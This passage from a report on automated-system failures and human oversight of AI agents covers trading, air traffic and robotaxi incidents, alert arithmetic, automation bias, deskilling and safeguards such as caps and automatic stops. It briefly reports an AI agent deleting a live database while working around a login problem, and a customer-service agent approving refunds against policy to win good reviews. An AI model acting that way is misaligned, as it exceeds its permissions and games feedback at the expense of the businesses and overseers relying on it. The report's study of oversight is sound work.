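Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the $2 million limit had triggered an automatic stop, the router would have halted within about a second, faster than any person could have reacted.

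These figures are rough. Knight didn't lose the money at a steady rate, and its final loss depended on the prices at which it later disposed of the shares. Removing the good code increased the rate. The SEC doesn't give the time of that mistake, but suppose it came after 30 minutes and every server running Power Peg did equal damage per minute. One server for 30 minutes and eight servers for 15 minutes make 150 server-minutes, at about $3.1 million each. The first 30 minutes would then have cost $92 million and the last 15 minutes $368 million. If the team had done nothing, the 45 minutes would have cost $138 million.

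Small daily losses can also add up to a large one if nobody detects them. The unnoticed rise in demand that cost the grocery chain 14,000 a day would cost about 2.5 million over six months.

The formula doesn't help when all the damage happens at once. The agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and a faster response afterwards would not have undone the deletion. The formula also omits the harm caused by stopping a system. Knight could have disconnected its router and lost some business that morning, but stopping an air traffic control system would do more harm.

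### Identical backups in British air traffic control

On 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic controllers shut down. It also followed fixed rules. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel for the aviation regulator, the CAA, traces the shutdown to one valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris.

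A flight plan lists waypoints, or named positions along the route. European software had added waypoints to this plan before passing it to NATS, the company that runs air traffic control. NATS's system had to find where the flight would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point, then looked for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates because the European software had added them. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. DVL was also in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

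The flight therefore seemed to leave Britain before it arrived. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as designed, so that controllers wouldn't receive a false route. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and disconnected itself too. Both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

The backup was mainly for hardware faults. Suppose each computer breaks down independently on 1% of days, and a plan that crashes the software arrives on 0.1% of days. One computer fails on about 1.1% of days. With an identical backup, both computers break down on only 0.01% of days, but the bad plan still crashes both, so the total falls to about 0.11%. A third identical computer would only reduce it to about 0.10%. Using different software on the backup could help more. NATS uses different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio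 and radar, but considers it expensive to develop and check.

Restarting the system didn't help either. A separate message system kept the flight plan at the front of its queue because it had never received confirmation that the plan had been processed. Each time engineers reconnected the two systems, it sent the plan again and caused another shutdown. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with 700 to 800 on a busy day.

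The system failed at 08:32, but controllers had up to four hours of stored flight data, so the first flight restrictions didn't begin until 11:00. NATS followed its normal procedure of trying its own engineers first, and spoke to the manufacturer only at 12:39. Automatic processing resumed less than two hours later, at 14:27. If NATS had called at 09:00 and the repair had taken as long, the system would have been restored at about 10:48, just before the first restrictions. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the earlier work of NATS's engineers helped the manufacturer rule out several causes.

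The review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75–100 million in total. NATS argued that stopping was the safest response because the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The panel thought the software should have put the faulty plan aside and continued with the rest.

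Later tests supported the panel. NATS found in June 2024 that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan to a person and kept running. That version had an extra check that NATS hadn't known about, which the supplier left out when it rewrote the software in 2021.

The system had successfully processed more than 15 million flight plans before the failure. By the rule for clean records, this is compatible with a failure rate of up to one in 5 million. That limit is too low, because some of those plans presumably went through the older version, which had the extra check.

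### Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis met unfamiliar conditions on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco (Waymo, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). The taxis use a learned driving system rather than a language model, but they are AI agents in the broad sense.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. During the San Francisco power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully. But in a statement reproduced by Stanford CIS (a centre for internet law and policy), Waymo said the requests arrived in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars standing in the street with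 hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis blocked others.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 cars each send a request for help once every ten hours, and staff can answer 180 requests an hour. The staff easily keep up with the 100 requests that arrive each hour. In a blackout, each car sends two requests an hour, so 2,000 arrive. After one hour, 1,820 are waiting, and a new request will wait about ten hours for an answer. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem.

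Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), thinks regulators should now demand proof that such cars can cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable, since an earthquake could cut the power and damage the roads at the same time.

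### What carries over to AI agents

The mechanisms behind these failures don't depend on whether a person wrote the rules or a model learned them. Many could affect an AI agent that buys stock for the grocery chain:

- The agent checks the stock level, spends an hour negotiating with suppliers and then places an order without checking again. The slow Enactor at AWS made the same mistake.
- A supplier confirms an order, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. It orders again, and keeps doing so, like Knight's eighth server.
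- A backup agent based on the same language model misreads the same invoice. Because a language model's answers can vary, the backup may get it right, but nobody should count on that.
- All 200 shops' agents ask head office for help during a strike, and the two people on duty can't keep up.

An agent's failures are harder to fix because the same input may not reproduce them. The flight plan crashed NATS's software every time, so engineers could isolate it, install a filter and test the fix. An agent may handle a confusing message correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, so engineers can't confirm a fix by rerunning the message once.

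### Whether improvisation helps

An agent's main advantage over a fixed rule is that it may respond sensibly to something its designers never considered. A language model might well have noticed that a flight to Paris can't leave British airspace over North Dakota. If it had then chosen the right exit point, no flight would have been delayed, but a wrong guess could have given controllers a false route, the outcome that the shutdown prevented.

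An agent that improvises can create a failure. The PocketOS agent deleted the live database while trying to get around a login problem, whereas a simple script would probably have stopped with an error message.

Two other stories suggest the same, but both are second-hand. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet, relays a CNBC report in which John Bruggeman, a security executive at the technology firm CBTS, describes an unnamed drinks manufacturer. Its AI system didn't recognise new holiday labels, treated them as an error and kept ordering more production, resulting in hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. The same article says IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds against company policy because they earned it good reviews. Neither story gives enough detail to check the cause.

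Whether improvisation is worth the risk depends on how much a wrong action costs compared with a stop. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar cases arise in a year, and each stop costs 100 in staff time and delay. A fixed rule stops on all of them, which costs 100,000. An agent that improvises solves 950, stops on 40 and does something harmful in 10. Its stops cost 4,000, so it saves money overall if the harmful actions cost less than 9,600 each on average.

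Ordering too many strawberries would cost far less than that figure, but deleting the chain's sales records could cost more than the whole year's savings in a single case. The calculation also needs an estimate of how often the agent acts harmfully. If it did so in 20 cases and solved 940, the break-even cost would fall to 4,800.

Harmful actions may also go undetected for longer when an agent guesses wrongly, because its output can look like normal work. The drinks manufacturer's extra production orders presumably looked normal until the cans piled up, whereas everyone who depended on NATS's software soon knew it had stopped. Even if an agent fails less often than a fixed rule, each failure can therefore do more damage.

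## What human overseers catch and what they miss

An AI agent's mistakes can look like normal work, so many organisations rely on people to spot them. To correct an error, an overseer must notice it, understand it and have a better alternative, as well as the time and authority to act.

### The conditions for correcting an error

Suppose the grocery chain's software orders 1,170 units for one shop instead of 117. To correct this, the manager has to see the order before it leaves at 10 p.m. and realise that the extra zero is a mistake, not an allowance for a local festival. She also has to know roughly what the right figure is and be able to change it in the software. If any of these conditions isn't met, the shop will receive 1,170 units in the morning.

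Human oversight failed for different reasons in the earlier cases. Knight Capital's staff didn't notice the problem in time because they hadn't read the warning emails. At PocketOS, nobody had time to intervene because the deletion took nine seconds. British air traffic staff knew their system had stopped, but they could only enter flight plans by hand, at less than a tenth of the normal rate.

The weakest condition limits what the others can achieve. Suppose a manager notices half of all serious errors, and each of the other four conditions holds 95% of the time. She then corrects about 41% of serious errors. Making the other four conditions hold every time would raise this only to 50%, while a clearer screen that let her notice 80% of serious errors would raise it to 65%.

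### Approving, supervising and reviewing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for human overseers. People "in the loop" approve each decision. People "on the loop" monitor the system and intervene in exceptional cases. People "over the loop" set its objectives and review its overall results.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 10 of them bad, and a person needs three minutes to check one properly. Checking every decision would take 500 hours of work a day, while checking only the 10 bad ones would take 30 minutes.

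| Form of oversight | What people check | Daily work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| approving each decision | all 10,000 | 500 hours | people stop checking carefully |
| supervising with the power to interrupt | the decisions that a monitor flags | about 10 hours | nobody sees what the monitor misses |
| reviewing afterwards | for example, 100 at random | 5 hours | the action has already happened |

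Approving every decision would take about 63 people working eight hours a day. Allowing ten seconds per decision would cut the work to 28 hours a day, but reviewers would then probably approve most decisions by reflex. AI agents make this worse because one task can involve many actions. An agent that does 200 tasks a day in 30 steps each would need 6,000 approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the three forms were meant for classifiers, which sort cases into categories and pass the answer to a person.

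Reviewing a random sample takes little work but usually misses rare errors. If 10 of 10,000 decisions are bad, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Sampling is much better at finding widespread faults. If a software update made 5% of decisions bad, a sample of the same size would almost certainly include at least one.

A company can use different forms of oversight for different actions. It could require approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting customer records, and review routine orders afterwards.

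### Alert arithmetic

Supervision depends on the monitor. Suppose it flags 90% of bad decisions and 2% of good ones, which sounds accurate. With 10,000 decisions a day, 0.1% of them bad, it produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 real alerts

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alerts

If a monitor raises about 209 alerts a day and only nine of them (4%) are real errors, checking them all at three minutes each takes over ten hours. One person working an eight-hour day can check 160 alerts and will find about seven of the nine errors. With the two left unchecked and one that the monitor missed, about three bad decisions get through each day.

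Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every bad decision, which would add only one real alert. If the monitor flagged 0.5% of good decisions instead of 2%, it would raise about 59 alerts, and one person could check them all in three hours.

The number of alerts is also a poor measure of how well the system is working. If bad decisions became ten times as common, the total would rise only from 209 to 288, because most alerts are false either way. The company should therefore track how many alerts turn out to be real.

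According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often cause disuse, meaning that people stop relying on an automated aid even when it would help them. A reviewer who dismisses 22 false alerts for each real one may well dismiss the real one too.

### Automation bias in recent experiments

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

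*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a measure of automation bias that counts only the cases in which someone first gave the right answer and then changed it to match the system's wrong one. Counting every wrong decision would exaggerate the bias, because people also make mistakes without help.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants first identified something on their own, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not how often people overlook a problem when no alert appears. These errors of omission matter at least as much to a company whose overseers only look at alerts.

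The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A manager who can accept a suggested order with one click but has to fill in a form to change it will probably let more mistakes through.

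The report adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds earlier research divided on whether time pressure always increases the bias, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people for their own decision before they see the system's reduces over-reliance, though it also gives up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Explanations are a less dependable remedy because they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. For example, a dispatcher can quickly check a proposed delivery route against a list of closed roads, but an explanation of why a customer is likely to default may be as hard to judge as the prediction itself.

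People's behaviour can also change after the first months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A trial of an oversight procedure in its first week may therefore be a poor guide to how people will behave the following year.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Even an overseer who resists automation bias may lack the skill to take over. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why better automation can make this more likely. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, whose controls followed fixed rules, but her argument also applies to learned systems because it concerns the tasks left to people.

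Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are the hardest. She has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, but she has had less practice than someone who runs the plant by hand. Physical skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire mainly by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation wouldn't have them.

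An operator who takes over suddenly also doesn't know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to a fault, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The system may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

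Oversight is also harder when the company bought the system because it decides better than people do. The overseer can't repeat the system's calculations in real time to check its decisions, and her own judgment is supposedly worse than the system's. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". At best, the overseer can judge whether a result looks acceptable.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise regularly on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the paper also recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

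The grocery chain could have managers place the order by hand one evening a month. If they order 100 units instead of 117, the chain loses about 12 in expected profit per order, or 28,800 a year across 200 shops. Whether the practice is worth that loss depends on how often the software fails and how badly an unpractised manager would do.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on loss of skill from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI image-recognition system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

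Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

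After the AI system was introduced, the detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With AI, the rate was 25.3%. The system therefore seems to add 2.9 points compared with unassisted examinations from the same months, but the rate was still 3.1 points lower than before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made the doctors in the comparison group worse at detection.

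However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for differences in patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

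Two other studies found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
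|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was the temporary improvement among less experienced doctors. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. Some doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small effect.

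*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre over three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons. This could hide some loss of skill.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors worked without it for a longer period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once the AI is gone. A company whose software breaks down for a day is closer to the Polish case, because its staff have to use the fallback before they have had time to readjust. The evidence is still thin, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

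### When a person and an AI do better together

An overseer might raise or lower a system's accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

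People and AI together did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. So the AI usually helped the people, but using only the better of the two would have been more accurate on average.

Results depended heavily on which one that was. If people were better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. If the AI was better alone, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three figures from each of two tasks in the same study:

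| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also know better when to trust the AI. People who spot barely half of the fake reviews, for example, have little basis for overruling a system that is right more often. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

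The experiments are now several years old. Most later studies have been narrower in scope, with results broadly consistent with the earlier findings. The experiments with film questions, for example, showed that people are poor at recognising bad advice. In the Norwegian study, only less experienced doctors benefited, although the study didn't test the AI alone.

AI systems have improved greatly since 2023 and probably now outperform people on more tasks, which would mean more cases in which a human's final say lowers average accuracy. An overseer who lowers accuracy can still reduce losses by preventing expensive errors. Suppose a system handles 10,000 payments and makes 20 errors that cost 100 each, plus one that costs 50,000. An overseer stops the large error but introduces 30 more small ones. The number of errors rises from 21 to 50, but their total cost falls from 52,000 to 5,000. In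 an experiment that counted only correct answers, the overseer would appear to do harm.

### When managers overrule a test

Overseers in real companies make such mistakes too. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The test used a statistical scoring system, not a modern AI model, to predict job success from applicants' answers. Managers saw the rating but could still hire anyone they preferred.

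The firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, and new staff spent their first weeks in paid training. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, introducing the test increased how long workers stayed by about 15% on average.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over either. Managers who made more exceptions made hires who left sooner, even when the applicants had similar ratings. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better staff. The researchers conclude that managers often made exceptions because of bias or error.

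Managers might have accepted shorter lengths of service in exchange for more productive workers, but at the firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that exceptions improved it. Their data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The study also compared managers who chose to make more or fewer exceptions, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned the freedom to make them. Exceptions did poorly on average, but some may still have been right.

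An override is most likely to help when it is based on a relevant fact that the system doesn't have. A shop manager may know that the council will close the road tomorrow, or see that a delivery has spoiled. A feeling that the software orders too much is a weaker reason to override it, because the software already has the sales figures that the feeling is based on.

Helpful and harmful overrides of the order rule can roughly cancel out. Suppose a road closure cuts average demand from 100 units to 40, with the same standard deviation of 20. The usual order of 117 would earn about 83. A manager who knows about the closure can order 57 and expect to earn about 132, a gain of 49. On an ordinary day, a manager who orders 100 instead of 117 to avoid waste loses about 12. Adjusting for five closures a year gains about 245, and 20 unnecessary cuts lose about 240.

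Banning overrides would lose the benefit of those based on facts the software lacks. The chain could instead ask managers to record the fact behind each change, and later compare the results with what the software's order would have earned. It could also add road closures to the software's data, which would give managers one less reason to intervene.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises it, such systems must have a design that allows human oversight while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

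- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Companies and public bodies that use such a system must ensure that its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, according to the text of the Act reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if the requirement would be disproportionate.

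These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

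Article 14 would probably cover a hiring test that learns from data, like the one Hoffman and colleagues studied, but it would not cover the grocery chain's fixed order rule, no matter how much damage that rule could do.

The Act covers understanding and authority well, but it sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of alerts per person. A company could train its overseer, give her a stop button and still send her 209 alerts a day. The Act also obliges the provider, usually the developer, to make awareness of automation bias possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects the system's design and the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause the bias. The article also suggests that authorities may find a duty about awareness hard to enforce.

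### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examines 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies expect.

If so, the requirement may do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable because a person has the final say, even if that person rarely catches its mistakes. Green (2021) argues that this lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the damage. An official who approves 300 benefit decisions a day can then take the blame for a software error she had no time to find. Green made a similar point about workload in the Financial Times in 2025, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

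He would shift the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

Green's first claim is too sweeping if applied to every kind of oversight. The bird experiment shows that people can improve on a system when they are good at the task, and a shop manager who knows about a closed road can easily correct an order. His demand for evidence is harder to dispute, and a company can meet part of it fairly cheaply. The grocery chain could add 20 deliberately wrong orders to the managers' queues over a month and stop those orders from reaching suppliers. If managers caught 14, the catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%.

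Bainbridge warns that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially increases its failures, so the chain should plant only a few wrong orders as tests and tell managers that it does this. It should plant some of them on busy days, because a manager who catches a wrong order on a quiet day may miss the same mistake in the week before Christmas.

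## Limits, staged release and plans that tolerate error

Even a careful manager will miss some wrong orders, so the grocery chain also needs protections that limit the damage from errors nobody notices. Some apply before a plan takes effect, some while the software is acting, and some after something has gone wrong.

### Assumptions with an expiry date

A plan can easily stay in use after the conditions it was tested under have changed if nobody is responsible for withdrawing it. OFHEO, for example, never re-estimated its model of mortgage defaults. One remedy is to write down what a plan depends on and set a date when its approval expires. The record for the order rule might state that average demand is 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, and that the chain last measured both in March. Approval could end in September, or earlier if a shop sells out on six days in one week.

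The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), guidance from the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, recommends much of this. A bank's model inventory should list each model's assumptions and limitations, when it was last validated and how often it will be validated. It should also give the model's "operating boundaries", the range of data used to estimate it. If the order rule was based on days with demand between 40 and 160 units, a festival with demand of 300 would be outside its boundaries.

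The main drawback of approvals that expire is the staff time needed to renew them. If a company has 50 models and each needs two days of checks twice a year, the checks take 200 working days a year, nearly a full-time job. Staff may also renew approvals without checking the models. Software that orders stock shouldn't switch off when its approval expires, because the shelves would be empty the next morning. It could keep running under tighter limits until someone has checked it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests a similar compromise for banks that urgently need a model before they have validated it.

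### Checking again before acting

The AWS outage began because a program checked its plan once, then applied it after a long delay. If newer plans arrive at random, every ten minutes on average, a check will be out of date about 0.2% of the time after one second, about 10% after a minute, and almost 100% after an hour. Repeating the check just before each change removes most of the risk, and combining the check and the change in a single step that no other program can interrupt removes the rest.

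After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the timing fault and add protections against applying incorrect plans before switching them back on. One sensible protection would be to reject any change that leaves an address without a machine. Such checks take little computing time, but they sometimes block a correct action. For example, a grocery system that rejects orders of zero units would block the correct order for a shop that is closing for repairs.

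### Release to a small share first

CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first and checked for problems before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since said that it will release such updates in stages.

A company can start even more cautiously by running a new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's output. When a model changes materially, the PRA expects banks to compare its outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes. This also applies to models that recalibrate themselves.

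The next stage is to let the new version act in a few places. If the grocery chain uses it in 20 of its 200 shops for four weeks, it will place 560 orders. A fault that affects one order in 100 will almost certainly appear, but one that affects one order in 1,000 has only a 43% chance of appearing. But if the new version earns an extra 12 a day in each shop, keeping it out of the other 180 shops for those four weeks costs about 60,000.

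Some problems only appear at full scale. Larger orders from 20 shops won't empty the warehouse, but larger orders from all 200 might.

Knight Capital also staged its release. According to the SEC, Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, on a limited number of servers each day. But the trading programme that needed the code didn't start until 1 August, so Knight presumably couldn't see how the code performed in real use during the installation. Nor did Knight discover in that time that one server was missing the code.

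### Caps on size and speed

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers that trade directly on stock markets to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The limits must apply to each customer's total and to the broker's own total. Brokers must also keep a written description of the controls and review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

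Limits on total activity matter because each action may look normal on its own. Knight traded 397 million shares in just over 4 million trades, an average of about 100 shares per trade, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped very few of them.

Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting to trade. The main monitoring tool measured positions only after trades, and it fell behind when volumes were high. A limit is more reliable if the software counts each order before sending it and blocks any that would exceed the limit.

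AWS is also adding limits on speed. One restricts how much capacity a load balancer (which spreads traffic across machines) can remove when its health checks fail. Another slows incoming work as the queue grows, which should help prevent backlogs like the one that delayed recovery in October 2025.

The grocery chain could cap each order at 200 units, which would block a mistaken order for 1,170. It would also need a cap on the total across all shops, because 200 orders of 200 units add up to 40,000, nearly twice what the warehouse can supply. The caps will sometimes block orders that the chain needs. If a festival raises one shop's average demand to 300 units, a cap of 200 would reduce profit by about 370 that day, unless a manager can raise the cap in time.

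### Comparing outputs with inputs

Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The 212 customer orders led to about 19,000 trades each. A separate program that compared only the number of shares customers wanted with the number the router had traded could have stopped the router almost immediately. Such a program doesn't depend on how the router works, so it can catch duplicated or lost orders whatever the cause.

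This comparison doesn't help if the input is wrong. If the grocery chain's forecast is wrong at 1,170 units and the software orders 1,170, the two figures still match. To catch the error, the chain would have to compare the order with something independent of the forecast, such as last week's sales. Staff also have to investigate harmless differences, for instance when a supplier rounds an order up to full boxes.

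### Automatic stops

A cap blocks one action, while an automatic stop shuts down all or part of the system. Knight had automatic stops for some strategies in one of its trading groups, triggered when profits or losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

Automatic stops can trigger wrongly, as AWS's safeguard did when it removed healthy machines. Engineers disabled it almost three hours after monitoring detected the problem and left it off until the afternoon. The new limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove in effect caps the safeguard.

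A company can work out roughly how many false stops it can afford. Suppose a serious fault occurs once every five years and costs 500,000 if staff have to find and stop it, but 50,000 if the software stops automatically. The automatic stop saves an average of 90,000 a year. If each false stop costs 5,000, the automatic stop is worth having as long as there are fewer than 18 false stops a year. In air traffic control a false stop costs far more, so the acceptable number would be much lower.

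CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that the Bank is considering measures that would limit or halt trading across whole markets if faulty AI models caused a collapse. These might prevent a chain reaction between firms, but a false alarm would also stop trading by firms whose software was working properly.

### Reversing actions and using a fallback

If a harmful action gets past the other protections, the company may still be able to reverse it. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final would have protected PocketOS's database if it had applied to the agent's command. The delay uses some storage, and customers who want their data deleted have to wait. Other actions can only be offset. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but not necessarily at the price it had paid.

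Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors that examiners at the OCC, a US bank regulator, may consider when assessing an AI system. The grocery chain could apply the same idea by letting an agent draft any order but requiring a person to approve those the supplier won't cancel.

The last protection is a fallback that people have practised. AWS had no established procedure for recovering the software that manages its servers, so it is building tests that run through the recovery. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could fall back on them during the outage, although updates between the copies and the affected region were badly delayed.

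A rehearsal should use a realistic workload, because working by hand may be far too slow for it, as it was in British air traffic control. The grocery chain's simplest fallback is to repeat the last order that a manager approved, which costs little as long as demand is steady. Head office should test this fallback for all 200 shops at once, because the suppliers may not be able to handle 200 emails.

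Many organisations haven't tested how they would manage without a supplier. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) summarises responses from 196 British financial firms. The firms classified many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans.

### How well the protections work

Measured evidence that staged release or automatic stops reduce harm is hard to find. Accidents show what can happen without a protection, but not how often the protection prevents harm. AWS doesn't estimate how much its changes would have shortened the outage, and the figure of 85,000 computers for CrowdStrike is only a calculation. Comparing companies with and without these protections would also be difficult, because the more careful companies probably differ in other ways.

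Requiring a protection doesn't guarantee that firms will put it in place. The market access rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it.

A company can collect some evidence itself by planting faults to test its automatic stops, as it can plant orders to test its managers, but it should plant the faults in a separate copy of the system. It should also record every false stop in live operation, so that it can compare the benefit of the stops with the harm the false ones cause.

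### Robust decision making

Caps and stops limit the damage from a plan that turns out to be wrong. A company can also choose a plan that does reasonably well even if the forecast behind it is wrong. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for choosing such plans, called robust decision making.

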